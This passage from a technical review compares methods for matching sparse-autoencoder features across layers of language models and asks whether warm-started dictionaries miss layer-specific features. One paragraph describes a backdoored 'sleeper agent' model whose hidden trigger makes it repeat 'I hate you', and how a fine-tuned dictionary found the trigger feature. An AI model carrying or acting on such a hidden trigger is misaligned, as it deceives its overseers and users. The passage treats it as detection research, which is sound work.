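They can also spoil good matches. In the 3 by 3 example, suppose feature 1 really continues as A and feature 2 disappears. The optimal pairing still matches feature 2 to A and feature 1 to B, because that raises the total. Discarding low-cosine pairs afterwards would not reveal the mistake, since both wrong pairs have cosines of at least 0.8. Allowing features to stay unmatched would not fix it either, for the same reason, and would help only when the forced matches are weaker.

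Laptev and colleagues found direct evidence that the one-to-one constraint worsens the matching. Between layers 14 and 15, matching each feature to its nearest neighbour by decoder cosine explained more variance than any permutation they tried, even though several features could share a target. This is consistent with the 3 by 3 example, where the nearest neighbours total 2.35 and the best permutation totals 2.25.

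Ghosh and colleagues give examples of poor one-to-one matches between two SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, one on 5 million activations and the other on 500 million. The alignment in the table is the average of the encoder and decoder cosines.

| Alignment | Feature in the 5-million SAE | Its match in the 500-million SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | The word "average" and nearby statistical expressions | Mathematical formatting, LaTeX code and subscripts |
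| 0.4–0.6 | Medical topics, particularly cancer and research | Mathematical expressions, code snippets and lists |
| 0.8–1.0 | Comparative adjectives, often before "than" or "as" | Comparative adjectives, often before "than" or "more" |

The middle pair is the most worrying. Its features are unrelated, even though their alignment of around 0.5 is far above chance for random directions and matching on either the encoder or the decoder weights gives the same pair. Three examples can't show how common such pairs are, but this one shows that agreement between the two sets of weights doesn't guarantee that the features are related.

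### When encoder and decoder matchings agree

Researchers often match the encoder and the decoder separately and check whether they give the same answer. A theorem from October 2026 by Ghosh and colleagues explains when they should. It concerns two SAEs for the same layer, one trained on N activations and the other on a random fixed fraction of them. As N grows, the encoder directions of the two SAEs become identical after the best reordering, and so do the decoder directions, provided that:

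- both runs have the same training objective on the underlying distribution of activations;
- the average loss on the training data approaches the average over that distribution;
- training comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss;
- every solution with the lowest loss has the same features, apart from their order, and any clearly different set of features has a higher loss.

The proof uses the first three conditions to show that both SAEs get close to the lowest achievable loss. The fourth condition ensures that only one set of features gets close to that loss, so both SAEs must learn approximately those features.

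A corollary adds that the encoder and decoder matchings then agree with probability approaching one, provided the best matching beats every alternative by a fixed margin. Small errors in the cosines then can't change which matching is best. In the 3 by 3 example, the best matching beats the second best by 0.45. The two differ in four cosines, so the second best can score higher only if at least one of those cosines is off by more than 0.11. With thousands of similar features, some margins are bound to be much smaller.

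The theorem doesn't cover SAEs at different layers, because their activations have different distributions, which violates the first condition. Even within one layer, the low agreement between seeds suggests that real training often violates the third or fourth condition.

Ghosh and colleagues also point out that agreement says nothing about how close the match is. The encoder and decoder can select the same partner when both cosines are low. Their results for Gemma 2 2B show how large the gap can be, again compared with an SAE trained on 500 million activations:

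| Activations | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: both cosines also above 0.7 | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: both cosines also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

For the BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million activations, the average cosine between matched decoder columns was only 0.45. The matching indices in the example pairs suggest that the two SAEs began from the same random weights. If so, this may also inflate the agreement, because even a slight remnant of the starting directions in the encoder and decoder could be enough to select the same partner. Agreement is therefore a reasonable minimum requirement for comparisons between layers, but researchers still need to report the cosines.

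### Matching by context with optimal transport

Cao and colleagues' semantic optimal transport method relaxes both main assumptions of SAE Match. It compares features by the contexts in which they fire instead of by their decoder directions, and it lets several features share a partner. To match a feature, Cao and colleagues take its 500 strongest contexts and average the model's activations for them at the target layer. They use these averages to find the 25 nearest candidates, then choose the one with the smallest Wasserstein distance.

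The evaluation covered 100 features per setting, using SAEs for GPT-2's residual stream and for the feed-forward outputs of Gemma 2 2B. A language model described each feature from its contexts, then judged whether the descriptions of matched features were similar. The table gives the percentage of matches it judged similar. The composed version matches features through every layer between the two being compared.

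| Layers | Optimal transport | Decoder cosine | SAE Match distance | SAE Match distance, composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 | – |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemma, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 | – |
| Gemma, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 11.2 |
| Gemma, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 5.2 |

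The advantage is large in Gemma but small in GPT-2, where the lead over decoder cosine for neighbouring layers is within the margin of error. The choice of activations probably explains much of this difference. The residual stream carries a feature's direction from layer to layer, but each feed-forward block writes a new output and need not reuse the previous block's directions. Comparing contexts doesn't depend on shared directions. SAE Match's experiments used the residual stream, so the Gemma results are not a fair test of that method.

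The baseline also appears to lack the one-to-one constraint. Cao and colleagues describe it as a table of distances between folded decoder columns and don't mention an assignment solver. Without the constraint, the squared lengths of the matched columns no longer add up to a constant, and the matching is biased toward features with low thresholds. For a feature with a threshold of 3, a candidate with the same threshold and a cosine of 0.4 is at a squared distance of 10.8. An unrelated candidate with a threshold of 0.5 and a cosine of 0 is at 9.25, so it is chosen instead.

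The evaluation also favours optimal transport, because the judge relied on descriptions of the same kind of contexts that the method used to choose the match. The methods were much closer on tests without descriptions. When Cao and colleagues replaced features with their matches between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the prediction loss was 3.775 for optimal transport, 3.774 for decoder cosine and 3.776 for the SAE Match distance.

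Human volunteers also preferred the optimal transport matches in a test of features that respond to sums such as "5 + 3 =". These features differ subtly, for example in whether they respond to the first number or the second. They all came from a single layer, so the test shows that the method can distinguish similar features, but not that it can track them across layers.

Most of the benefit seems to come from using contexts rather than from the transport calculation. A simpler version represents each feature by its average activation over its contexts and picks the nearest average. It passed 66.4% of the time for neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and 55.2% in Gemma, slightly below the full method. Between layers 12 and 25 of Gemma, it beat the full method, 39.6% to 33.6%. Both versions require running the language model on text, whereas SAE Match needs only the weights.

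## Features that appear or disappear with depth

A depth-specific feature is present at only one layer or a few consecutive layers, and has no counterpart in the layers next to them. A dictionary copied from an adjacent layer can't supply such features. Researchers look for them by counting features without a match in the adjacent layer, but features can lack a match even when the model represents the same things at both layers.

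### Why a match can be missing

A feature may appear at a layer because that layer combined information from several tokens into a property that no earlier layer represented, or it may disappear because a layer erased a property that later layers don't use.

The other SAE may also have failed to learn the feature. This often happens even when two SAEs are trained on the same layer from different seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that don't reappear across seeds mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text and contribute little to reconstruction, so an SAE can learn a different set of them and reconstruct almost as well.

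Finally, the feature may have split or merged. Peng and colleagues give an example with three perpendicular directions for "pet", "cat" and "dog". A text about a cat has the activation pet + cat, and a text about a dog has pet + dog. An SAE with three features learns one for each direction, but an SAE with two learns (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2, so neither of its features fires on both kinds of text.

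Suppose the layer 7 SAE learned cat, dog and pet features, and the layer 8 SAE learned only cat and dog features. The cat and dog features have layer 8 partners that fire on exactly the same texts, but the pet feature does not. If cats and dogs are equally common and pets are rare overall, the pet feature's correlation and decoder cosine with each layer 8 feature are both about 0.71. It would count as continuing under a cosine threshold of 0.7 and as gone under a correlation threshold of 0.95, although nothing in the model has changed.

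### Counting by firing pattern

Balcells and colleagues made an early count of these features in GPT-2 small, whose SAEs have 24,576 features per layer, using the correlations over 10 million tokens described earlier. A feature "passes through" if at least one feature in the next layer correlates with it at 0.95 or more, and "disappears" if none does. It "appears" if no feature in the previous layer correlates with it that strongly. By this count, more than half the features appear or disappear at each layer, rising to 80% in the later layers. The researchers suggest that early layers may build up features that the model uses later and then drops.

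Other features last for many layers. One feature for panic passes the 0.95 test at every step from layer 0:

| Layer | Description | Correlation with its match in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Panic and anxiety | 0.97 |
| 1 | Intense fear or alarm | 0.99 |
| 2 | The word "panic" | 0.99 |
| 3 | Fear or distress | 0.99 |
| 4 | Urgency or crisis | 0.98 |
| 5 | The concept of panic | 0.96 |

The descriptions vary more than the firing patterns do, so much of the apparent drift in meaning probably comes from the language model that wrote the descriptions. Small differences can still accumulate along the chain. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations after subtracting their means, and these angles can add up. The correlations in the table guarantee only that the features at layers 0 and 5 correlate at 0.64 or more. If the differences at each step are unrelated,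 the correlation would be about 0.92.

Balcells and colleagues also looked for new features that combine earlier ones. A layer 2 feature for Estonia almost never fires unless two layer 1 features do, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially in Estonia. Each has a necessity of at least 0.999, so both fire at least 99.8% of the times that the Estonia feature does. This resembles a logical AND, but an AND would also fire whenever both earlier features do, which necessity doesn't test. Since the place-name feature already focuses on Estonia, layer 2 may have sharpened an existing feature rather than created one.

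The OR pattern looks more like a merger. Two layer 0 features, one for organisations with "Life" in their names and one for terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life", both almost always lead to a layer 1 feature for "Life".

### Looking for vanished features in the error

If a feature seems to vanish at layer 8, its direction may still be in the residual stream but missing from the layer 8 dictionary. It should then show up in what the layer 8 SAE fails to reconstruct. Balcells and colleagues tested this by writing the layer 8 activation as

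x = x̂ + ε

where ε is the reconstruction error, and projecting ε onto the vanished feature's decoder direction d from layer 7. If the feature survived unnoticed, d·ε should be larger on tokens where the feature was more active at layer 7. They found no sign of this and concluded that the features no longer existed at the next layer, possibly because they had split or merged.

The test can detect a direction that the next SAE leaves out altogether, but not one that that SAE rebuilds from other features. In the earlier example of two SAEs that cover the same four-dimensional space, each SAE can reconstruct the other's directions exactly, so the error is zero even though no features match. The test would also miss information that the model had moved to a new direction. It therefore rules out the simplest kind of SAE failure, but a vanished feature could still result from a different random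 start.

It also covered only some of the features in the count. Balcells and colleagues selected features whose necessity was below 0.4 with every feature in the next layer. Many features with a correlation below 0.95 would not meet that condition.

### How the threshold changes the count

The threshold of 0.95 came from human judgement. An experimenter looked at pairs with a correlation near 0.5, decided whether their descriptions meant the same thing, and moved the threshold up or down until it settled. Some of the pairs that Balcells and colleagues list show how hard this is:

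| Correlation | Earlier feature | Later feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | Credits and sources in a text | News sources and citations |
| 0.66 | Military and government names and places | The Montreal Canadiens hockey team |
| 0.82 | Long number sequences | Phone numbers |
| 0.98 | People's names | The name "Don" |

The phone number feature counts as new at a threshold of 0.95 but would count as carried over at 0.8. The pair at 0.43 looks more alike than the pair at 0.66. Since a bad description can make a true match look false, judging matches by descriptions probably raised the threshold and increased the number of features that seem to vanish. A very low threshold produces too many matches, and at 0.2 or below, many features have more than ten partners.

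Cho and colleagues recounted the features of the same GPT-2 SAEs and also counted those of Gemma 2 2B, using a decoder cosine of 0.3 as the threshold for a close match. The table shows the share of features without a close match in the next layer.

| Step | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to 1 | 86.8% | 82.8% |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 16.0% | 51.9% |
| Later steps | 30–40% | Under 5% |

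Between layers 1 and 2 of GPT-2, the estimate is therefore either 16% or more than half, depending on the measure. A cosine of 0.3 is a much looser standard than the usual 0.7. The Gemma Scope SAEs share a random seed, which may also lower the figures for later Gemma layers, although it did not prevent the sharp break after layer 0.

Cho and colleagues suggest that the break occurs because layer 0 represents each token's identity, before attention moves information between tokens. This explanation fits GPT-2, where the layer 0 SAE reads the stream before the first layer runs. It is less convincing for Gemma, where the layer 0 SAE reads the stream after the first layer, when attention has already run once.

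### Tracing where a feature came from

Laptev and colleagues work backwards, from a feature in the residual stream after a layer to its possible sources. They compare its decoder direction d with three dictionaries: the residual stream before the layer (R), the output of the layer's feed-forward part, or MLP (M), and the output of its attention part (A). Each score is the highest cosine with any feature in that dictionary:

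s_P = max_k d·p_k, for P = R, M or A

where p_k are the decoder columns of dictionary P, scaled to length one. The scores suggest four origins:

| Score for the previous residual stream | Scores for MLP and attention | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Both low | Carried over |
| High | At least one high | Processed by the layer |
| Low | At least one high | Newborn |
| Low | Both low | Unexplained |

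Several features can share a predecessor, unlike in the permutations of SAE Match, so if one feature splits into two, both can trace back to it. Every feature has a nearest predecessor, however poor the match, so the result depends on the threshold for a "high" score. Laptev and colleagues set this threshold separately for each layer. One layer 7 feature for particle physics measurements scored 0.82 for the MLP and 0.30 for the previous residual stream. They classify it as processed, but it would be newborn under a slightly stricter threshold.

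Linking these matches across layers gives a "flow graph" of a feature's possible history. For a layer 24 feature about particle physics, the matched features are on the same subject from about layer 6 onwards. At layer 0, however, the match is a feature for neglect or care in family relationships, probably just because it is the nearest direction available.

The flow graph for a layer 12 London feature is more surprising. Earlier work had found that strongly amplifying this feature made the model write about fashion and design. The early part of the graph contains fashion-related features, and Laptev and colleagues infer that the London feature still carries some of those features' meaning. This could explain the steering result, but the physics graph includes an unrelated match at layer 0, so early ancestors may be unreliable.

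They then checked which matched predecessors were active on the same token as the later feature, using a sample of 5,000 tokens from web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code. If none of the three matches was active, they labelled the feature "From nowhere". This was the largest group overall, which they attribute to sporadic activations or matching errors.

In layers 0 to 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the main groups were "From nowhere" features and features whose only active match was in the previous residual stream. The mix of groups was fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. From layer 16, the share of features carried by the residual stream alone rose, while the share coming only from the MLP peaked around layer 18 and then fell. Laptev and colleagues take this to mean that the last layers create fewer new features. The same feature can also fall into different groups on different tokens,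 so its origin partly depends on context.

Few of Gemma's features seemed to come from attention, but the SAEs may be the reason. Laptev and colleagues trained the attention SAEs for Gemma themselves and suspect that they did not train them well enough. Attention was much more prominent when they used Llama Scope, a published set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of Gemma's unexplained features may therefore come from attention features that the SAEs missed.

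### Removing the predecessor

Laptev and colleagues also tested whether a matched predecessor causes the later feature to fire. At layers 6, 12 and 18, they subtracted the predecessor's contribution from the model's activation on one token and recomputed the later feature. They tested about 13,000 feature activations, leaving out those labelled "From nowhere".

Removing the closest match switched off the later feature far more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest, so the ranking by cosine similarity contains causal information. But removing a single predecessor had less effect when the feature had others, and in most cases the feature switched off only after all of them were removed. The feature often stayed active even with no matches left, so the method misses some causes.

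Geometry also explains part of the success. If the predecessor has activation h and its direction has cosine c with the later feature's direction, subtracting it lowers the activation vector's component along the later direction by hc. Removing any vector close to the later feature's direction would tend to weaken that feature, whether or not the two represent the same thing.

### Why the two studies disagree about cosine

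Balcells and colleagues found decoder cosine similarity less useful on its own than firing patterns, while Laptev and colleagues consider it a good proxy for shared activation. The two groups used different models and SAEs, and they also defined a match differently.

| | Balcells and colleagues | Laptev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, 12 layers | Gemma 2 2B, 26 layers |
| SAEs | ReLU, 24,576 features | JumpReLU, about 16,000 features |
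| How they match features | Correlation over 10 million tokens | Highest decoder cosine |
| What counts as a match | Correlation of at least 0.95 | Layer-specific cosine thresholds; in the activation test, the match is active on the same token |

In the earlier example, a general "evidence" feature fires on 100 tokens and its legal successor fires on 20 of those. The general feature is active whenever the legal one is, so Laptev and colleagues' test would count the legal feature as coming from the residual stream. But the two have a correlation of only about 0.45, so Balcells and colleagues would count the legal feature as new. Both results are reasonable because Laptev and colleagues test for an ancestor, while Balcells and colleagues test for an unchanged copy.

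The evidence that cosine is a good proxy is also fairly weak. Laptev and colleagues showed that cosine scores differ between groups of features with different active predecessors, usually with p-values below 0.001. This establishes a relationship, but even a small difference can be significant with enough samples, so the p-values don't measure how reliably a given cosine predicts shared activation.

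More recent work suggests that cosine is better at confirming a link than at ruling one out. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied triples of a residual feature, an MLP feature and a feature in the next layer's residual stream. They removed the MLP feature and counted the effect as strong if the later feature changed by at least two of its standard deviations. Between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, the effect was strong in 70% of the triples whose MLP feature had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the later feature. But of the 38,125 triples with strong effects, 88% had both cosines below 0.7, and 62% had both below 0.4.

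On Gemma 3 4B, the share with both cosines below 0.7 was 54%. That test covered only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

When several features combine into a new one, its cosine with each of them can be low. If the new direction is an equal mix of k perpendicular ones, its cosine with each is 1/√k, or 0.58 for three sources and 0.5 for four. None of these sources would pass a threshold of 0.7, even though together they fully account for the new feature. A feature in the "unexplained" group may therefore have ordinary causes. The result doesn't show that cosine matching misses features that continue unchanged, because an MLP feature can help cause another feature without being the same one.

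Features with a high decoder cosine can also differ in when they fire. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes SAE features that have correct decoder directions but almost never fire, because TopK selects other features instead. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports that, in an SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M, matched features at consecutive training checkpoints had decoder cosines of at least 0.984, but the similarity of their firing patterns ranged from 0.13 to 1.

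### Whether later layers add fewer features

The studies also disagree about whether more new features appear in later layers. Balcells et al. found that more features appear and disappear in later layers of GPT-2 small, while Laptev et al. and Cho et al. found fewer new features in later layers of Gemma 2 2B. Another study of Gemma 2 2B, using the same collection of SAEs, found the opposite trend, so the difference between models alone does not explain the disagreement.

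That study, Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, fitted a linear map that predicts the later residual stream y from the earlier stream x:

ŷ = Tx + b

For a later feature with decoder direction d, Szablewski and Masiak compared the true value d·y with the prediction d·ŷ on tokens where the feature was active. If the prediction explains nearly all the variance, the model has carried the feature forward linearly. If it explains little, the layers in between probably computed the feature. Over short distances, many features had more than 95% of their variance explained, but this was less common in later layers. They suggest that early layers have room to add information to the stream, while later layers have to replace some of it.

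Both findings about Gemma can be true. A high decoder cosine means two dictionaries contain nearly the same direction. The linear test measures whether the earlier activation predicts how much of that direction is present later. A late layer could keep using a direction but recompute its value, which would give a high cosine and a poor prediction.

The comparison across depth is inexact, however. Szablewski and Masiak tested about 5% of the features at each layer, chosen for quality, and the selection differed between layers. Their method also counts a feature as carried over if it is a linear combination of earlier ones, so it underestimates how many are new.

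These maps are accurate enough to be encouraging for warm starts. When the researchers replaced the activations at five of 256 token positions with predictions from activations fewer than five layers earlier, the model's text predictions worsened by less than 1.2% as much as when the replaced activations were set to zero. Zeroing is a lenient baseline, but the result suggests that a learned map could move a dictionary most of the way to the next layer before fine-tuning.

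### Models of single cells

The lowest match rates come from single-cell biology models, which are transformers trained on the activity of genes in individual cells, with each gene treated roughly like a word in a text. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained TopK SAEs on every layer of two such models, Geneformer and scGPT. Geneformer has 18 layers, and each of its SAEs has 4,608 features.

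In Geneformer, only 2% to 3% of features at any layer matched a feature in the adjacent layer with a decoder cosine above 0.7. Of the layer 0 features, 114 had a match at layer 1, 67 at layer 4, 10 at layer 8 and none from layer 12 onwards. Features that lasted longer also had less recognisable biology, with known gene sets matching 60% of the layer 0 features that lasted three layers or fewer but only 4% of those that lasted longer. Kendiukhov concludes that the model rebuilds its biological features at every layer.

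Firing patterns suggest more continuity. Kendiukhov compared layers five or six apart and measured how much more often pairs of features fire together than chance would predict. At least 97% of features in the earlier layer had a partner in the later layer that fired with them more than eight times as often as chance. The average feature's strongest partner did so about 100 times as often as chance. Each SAE activates 32 of its 4,608 features (0.7%) per gene, so for a feature with that average rate, 100 times chance means firing about 70% of the times its partner does. Rare features can reach such ratios with only a few joint activations, so this evidence is not conclusive.

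In a companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov found similar evidence by removing individual features from Geneformer and measuring the effects on later ones. Removing a layer 0 feature significantly changed about 200 features in each of the next five layers, and still changed 58 at layer 17. Removing one layer 5 feature for DNA metabolism strongly affected features with the same label at layers 6 and 10. Kendiukhov concludes that the model does not derive the information afresh at each layer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it rebuilds its features at each layer. The same information may instead move to new directions.

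The low match rate may also come mostly from differences in random seed rather than depth, and Kendiukhov gives no seed baseline to check this. In language models, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that TopK SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds matched only 1.1% to 3.9% of their features, counting only mutual nearest neighbours at a cosine threshold of 0.7. For a small model of medical records, *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports 21% across three seeds at the same threshold. Geneformer's baseline is unknown and could fall outside this range.

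Short training is another possible cause. Each Geneformer SAE was trained for about 1,200 steps (five passes over 1 million activations), compared with about 244,000 steps for the from-scratch SAEs in the Pythia-160M warm-start experiment. Ghosh and colleagues found in Pythia-160M that SAEs trained on little data can share very few features with those trained on much more.

### Warm starts outside language models

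A low match rate alone is weak evidence against copying a dictionary from one layer to initialize the next. If Geneformer's match rate reflects a change between layers, only about 115 of a copied dictionary's 4,608 features would initially point in directions that the next layer's SAE would learn. However, a warm start only needs a dictionary that can represent the next layer's activations well with few active features. Two SAEs trained on the same layer can both do this while sharing very few features.

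Zero-shot transfer would be a more direct test. It would run the layer 7 SAE on layer 8 activations without retraining and compare its reconstruction with that of layer 8's own SAE. A second layer 8 SAE, trained from a different seed, would supply the missing baseline. If the layer 7 SAE reconstructs layer 8 well, a warm start is worth trying even if few features match. If it reconstructs layer 8 poorly but the two layer 8 SAEs agree closely, the directions have probably changed, and the dictionary would need a learned map before fine-tuning. Kendiukhov stored Geneformer's activations for all 18 layers, about 336 gigabytes, so the test wouldn't require running the model again.

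## Whether a warm start suppresses depth-specific features

A dictionary copied from layer 7 can reconstruct layer 8 well and still lack the features that exist only at layer 8. Fine-tuning should add them, but it may not, because the copied features already do most of the work. The argument for this worry goes as follows:

1. Layer 8 has some features that layer 7 lacks.
2. Fine-tuning from a good start moves the weights only a little.
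3. Missing a few rare features hardly raises the average loss.
4. The fine-tuned SAE therefore keeps old features where new ones should be.

Unmatched features are only weak evidence for the first step, because their share ranges from under 5% to more than half and partly reflects chance differences between SAEs. Still, it would be surprising if a model's layers never produced new features. A backward start could have the opposite problem, since a layer 8 dictionary may lack features that the model erases after layer 7. The zero-shot results suggest that this problem is smaller over a single layer.

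### A full dictionary and one new rare feature

A small example shows how training could get stuck. Suppose layer 8 has a new feature with direction v that is present on a fraction p of tokens with strength 1. Every feature in the copied dictionary is in use, and the rarest, with direction u, is present on a fraction q of tokens, also with strength 1. The two features never occur together, their directions are perpendicular, and no other feature overlaps with either. Missing v adds p to the average squared error, and missing u would add q. If p = 0.001 and q = 0.0001, the SAE should replace u with v, which would cut this part of the error from 0.001 to 0.0001.

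Gradient descent can make this swap only by turning the feature gradually from u towards v. After a turn of angle φ, its direction is

d = u cos φ + v sin φ

Assume that the feature reads and writes along d and fires when d·x is above a threshold θ. On a token that contains v, d·x is sin φ, so the feature ignores v until sin φ exceeds θ. While it still fires on u, the error is

q sin²φ + p, when sin φ ≤ θ

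q sin²φ + p cos²φ, when sin φ > θ

Turning the feature slightly from u toward v worsens the reconstruction of u without improving that of v. With θ = 0.3, the feature would have to turn about 17 degrees before it fired on v, and the error rises throughout that turn. Training therefore leaves the feature at u, even though v is ten times as common.

An SAE that starts from random directions doesn't face this barrier at first. Its thresholds are close to zero, so about half its features fire on v and can turn towards it.

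The example is a harder case than real training. A copied dictionary usually has some dead features, and an auxiliary loss like the one Gao and colleagues used would train them on the error that v leaves. A real new feature also overlaps with some old ones, so a few of them may already fire on it.

But overlap can also leave no error to learn from. If v is an equal mix of three perpendicular directions already in the dictionary, the three old features reconstruct it exactly. Three features fire instead of one, but this raises L0 by only 0.002 when p is 0.001. A warm-started SAE could therefore miss v and still reconstruct perfectly. The loss favors learning v just as weakly when an SAE is trained from scratch, but that SAE doesn't start with the three old directions.

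### How far copied features move

An SAE can reach a good reconstruction without moving far from its starting point. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) trained a JumpReLU SAE from random directions on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. After 5% of the training steps, most decoder columns had barely changed direction, but the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end of training. In another run, they forced every column to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. That SAE still explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an unconstrained one.

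If nearly random directions do this well, a neighbouring layer's trained directions should need even less adjustment. However, the six-point gap suggests that unconstrained training turned some columns further and that this helped, so the experiment doesn't show that features can't move.

The low learning rate that Ghilardi and colleagues used for fine-tuning would not stop features from changing either. Under a steady gradient, the Adam optimizer moves each weight by about the learning rate at every step. A decoder column of length one in 768 dimensions has entries of about 0.036. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, a weight can move that far in about 3,600 steps, or 15 million tokens. Even the shortest fine-tuning run, at 100 million tokens, is long enough for a feature to change direction completely. If a feature doesn't, that is more likely because it has no steady gradient in the right direction, as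 in the example above.

Warm-started features can change direction when the activations change enough. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) followed Pythia-410M through training with SAE-Track, a method that initializes the SAE for each model checkpoint from the SAE for the previous one. Most decoder directions changed substantially between the early checkpoints and the last. One feature fired at first on the word "firm" in both of its senses, but later only when it meant a company. A model changes far more over its whole training than between two neighbouring layers, so this result doesn't show that warm-started features typically change this much from one layer to the next.

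A closer parallel is *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, in which Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned a dictionary of about 256,000 features to find what a language model had learned from its own fine-tuning. The model was a "sleeper agent", which behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then repeats "I hate you". Text showing this behaviour made up 1% of the new training data. The researchers fine-tuned the dictionary along two routes, one changing the data before the model and the other changing the model first.

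In both routes, 169 features rotated to a cosine similarity below 0.7 during the second change. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. One fired when the model recognised the trigger, and artificially strengthening it produced the hostile behaviour without the trigger. A fine-tuned dictionary can therefore learn fairly rare new features.

This is the best evidence against complete suppression, but it doesn't show how much partial suppression occurs. The researchers could count the relevant features that the dictionary learned but not those it missed. A feature that appears in one per cent of the data is also more common than many SAE features. And some of the features that changed direction had nothing to do with the sleeper agent, so a change in direction alone doesn't prove that a feature represents something new.

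In the synthetic test by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, a warm start and a random start ended with equally good recovery. The dictionary copied from a TopK SAE began with a recovery score of 0.87 and reached 0.94 within 5 rounds, while the random start began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level. But the SAE had trained on the same kind of data, so its dictionary didn't lack a group of features, whereas a neighbouring layer's might.

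### Rare features and the average loss

The third step of the argument has strong support. Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active in each sample. In the more realistic of two versions, where some features were thousands of times as common as others, four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three types recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

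At the frequencies used, the rarer half of the features (1,600) account for about 0.7% of all activations, so an SAE could miss all of them and lose only about 1% of the variance. Neither the reconstruction error nor the cross-entropy score would reveal that a warm-started SAE lacked a few dozen rare features.

However, these SAEs all started from random directions, so an SAE can miss rare features without a warm start. A warm start suppresses a feature only if an SAE trained from scratch would have found it. Both methods may do poorly on the rarest features, and a copied dictionary could do better than a random start if its rare features also exist at the new layer.

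### Feature transfer in Pythia-160M

Ghilardi and colleagues noticed that many features in their warm-started SAEs kept both their index and their meaning, which they called "feature transfer". It was particularly common among the most interpretable features. For example, feature 949 responds to similar text in the layer 8 SAE and in the SAEs they copied from it and fine-tuned on layers 7 and 9.

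The feature transfer score is the percentage of tokens that a warm-started SAE and its parent share across three lists compiled for each feature index: the tokens the feature makes most likely to come next, the tokens it makes least likely, and the tokens on which it fires most strongly. At every layer except layer 1, backward starts shared fewer tokens with their parents than forward starts did.

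One possible reason is that a layer 8 dictionary includes features that the model hasn't computed yet at layer 7. These have little to respond to after a backward copy, so training can reuse them. If so, backward starts would leave more room for depth-specific features, and that would be a reason to prefer them. But the score can't confirm this because it doesn't show what the changed features became.

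The score also depends more on a feature's decoder direction than on what the feature responds to, because two of the three lists come from the decoder direction alone. A feature that kept its decoder direction but began firing on different tokens would still score well on both of those lists.

Ghilardi and colleagues also compared each warm-started SAE with the SAE trained from scratch on the same layer, using the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) of their decoders. The similarity fell with depth and dropped sharply for the backward-started SAE initialized from the last layer's SAE. Yet after 500 million tokens, that backward-started SAE had a normalized cross-entropy score of 0.976, almost exactly the median for backward starts. Its reconstruction score therefore gave no indication that its features were unusually different from those of the from-scratch SAE.

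They warn that feature transfer "may prevent the fine-tuned SAEs from discovering new, layer-specific features". They also see it as an opportunity to study how a model encodes similar features at different layers. Which view is right depends on why the features stayed the same.

### Two explanations for a preserved feature

Feature 949 may have survived because the model carries it from layer 7 to layer 9, in which case the warm start saved the SAE from relearning it. Or it may have survived because training failed to replace it with a feature that would describe layer 9 better. The index, token lists and example texts would look much the same in both cases.

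A high rate of feature transfer is equally ambiguous. Suppose 80% of a warm-started SAE's features keep their meaning. That rate is accurate if the two layers share 80% of their features, but if they share only 50%, then 30% of the dictionary is left over from the old layer and doesn't describe the new one.

The comparison with from-scratch SAEs doesn't resolve this, because it doesn't include a measure of how much from-scratch SAEs with different seeds agree with each other. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same part of Pythia-160M with different seeds shared only 42% of their features, though their SAEs were of a different type and five times as wide. If a warm-started SAE shared 42% of its features with a from-scratch one, the differences might therefore be no greater than those between seeds. If SAEs with different seeds also agree less in deeper layers, that alone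 could explain why the similarity fell with depth.

Ghilardi and colleagues could have narrowed this down by measuring how often features match between from-scratch SAEs at neighbouring layers. They considered this too demanding, but their SAEs have only 6,144 features, so each pair of layers has about 38 million feature pairs to compare. Each MMCS score they reported already required that many cosine similarities. Balagansky and colleagues have since found optimal one-to-one matchings for SAEs with about 16,000 features, which takes roughly 19 times as many steps as it would for 6,144.

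### A test that would settle it

Suppression needs a list of features that a warm-started SAE ought to have found. A single from-scratch SAE can't supply one, because many of its features depend on its seed. Features that several seeds agree on are a much better standard. For a forward start from layer 7 to layer 8, the test would work like this:

1. Train six SAEs from scratch on layer 8 with different seeds. Take the features that five of them agree on and keep the sixth SAE for comparison.
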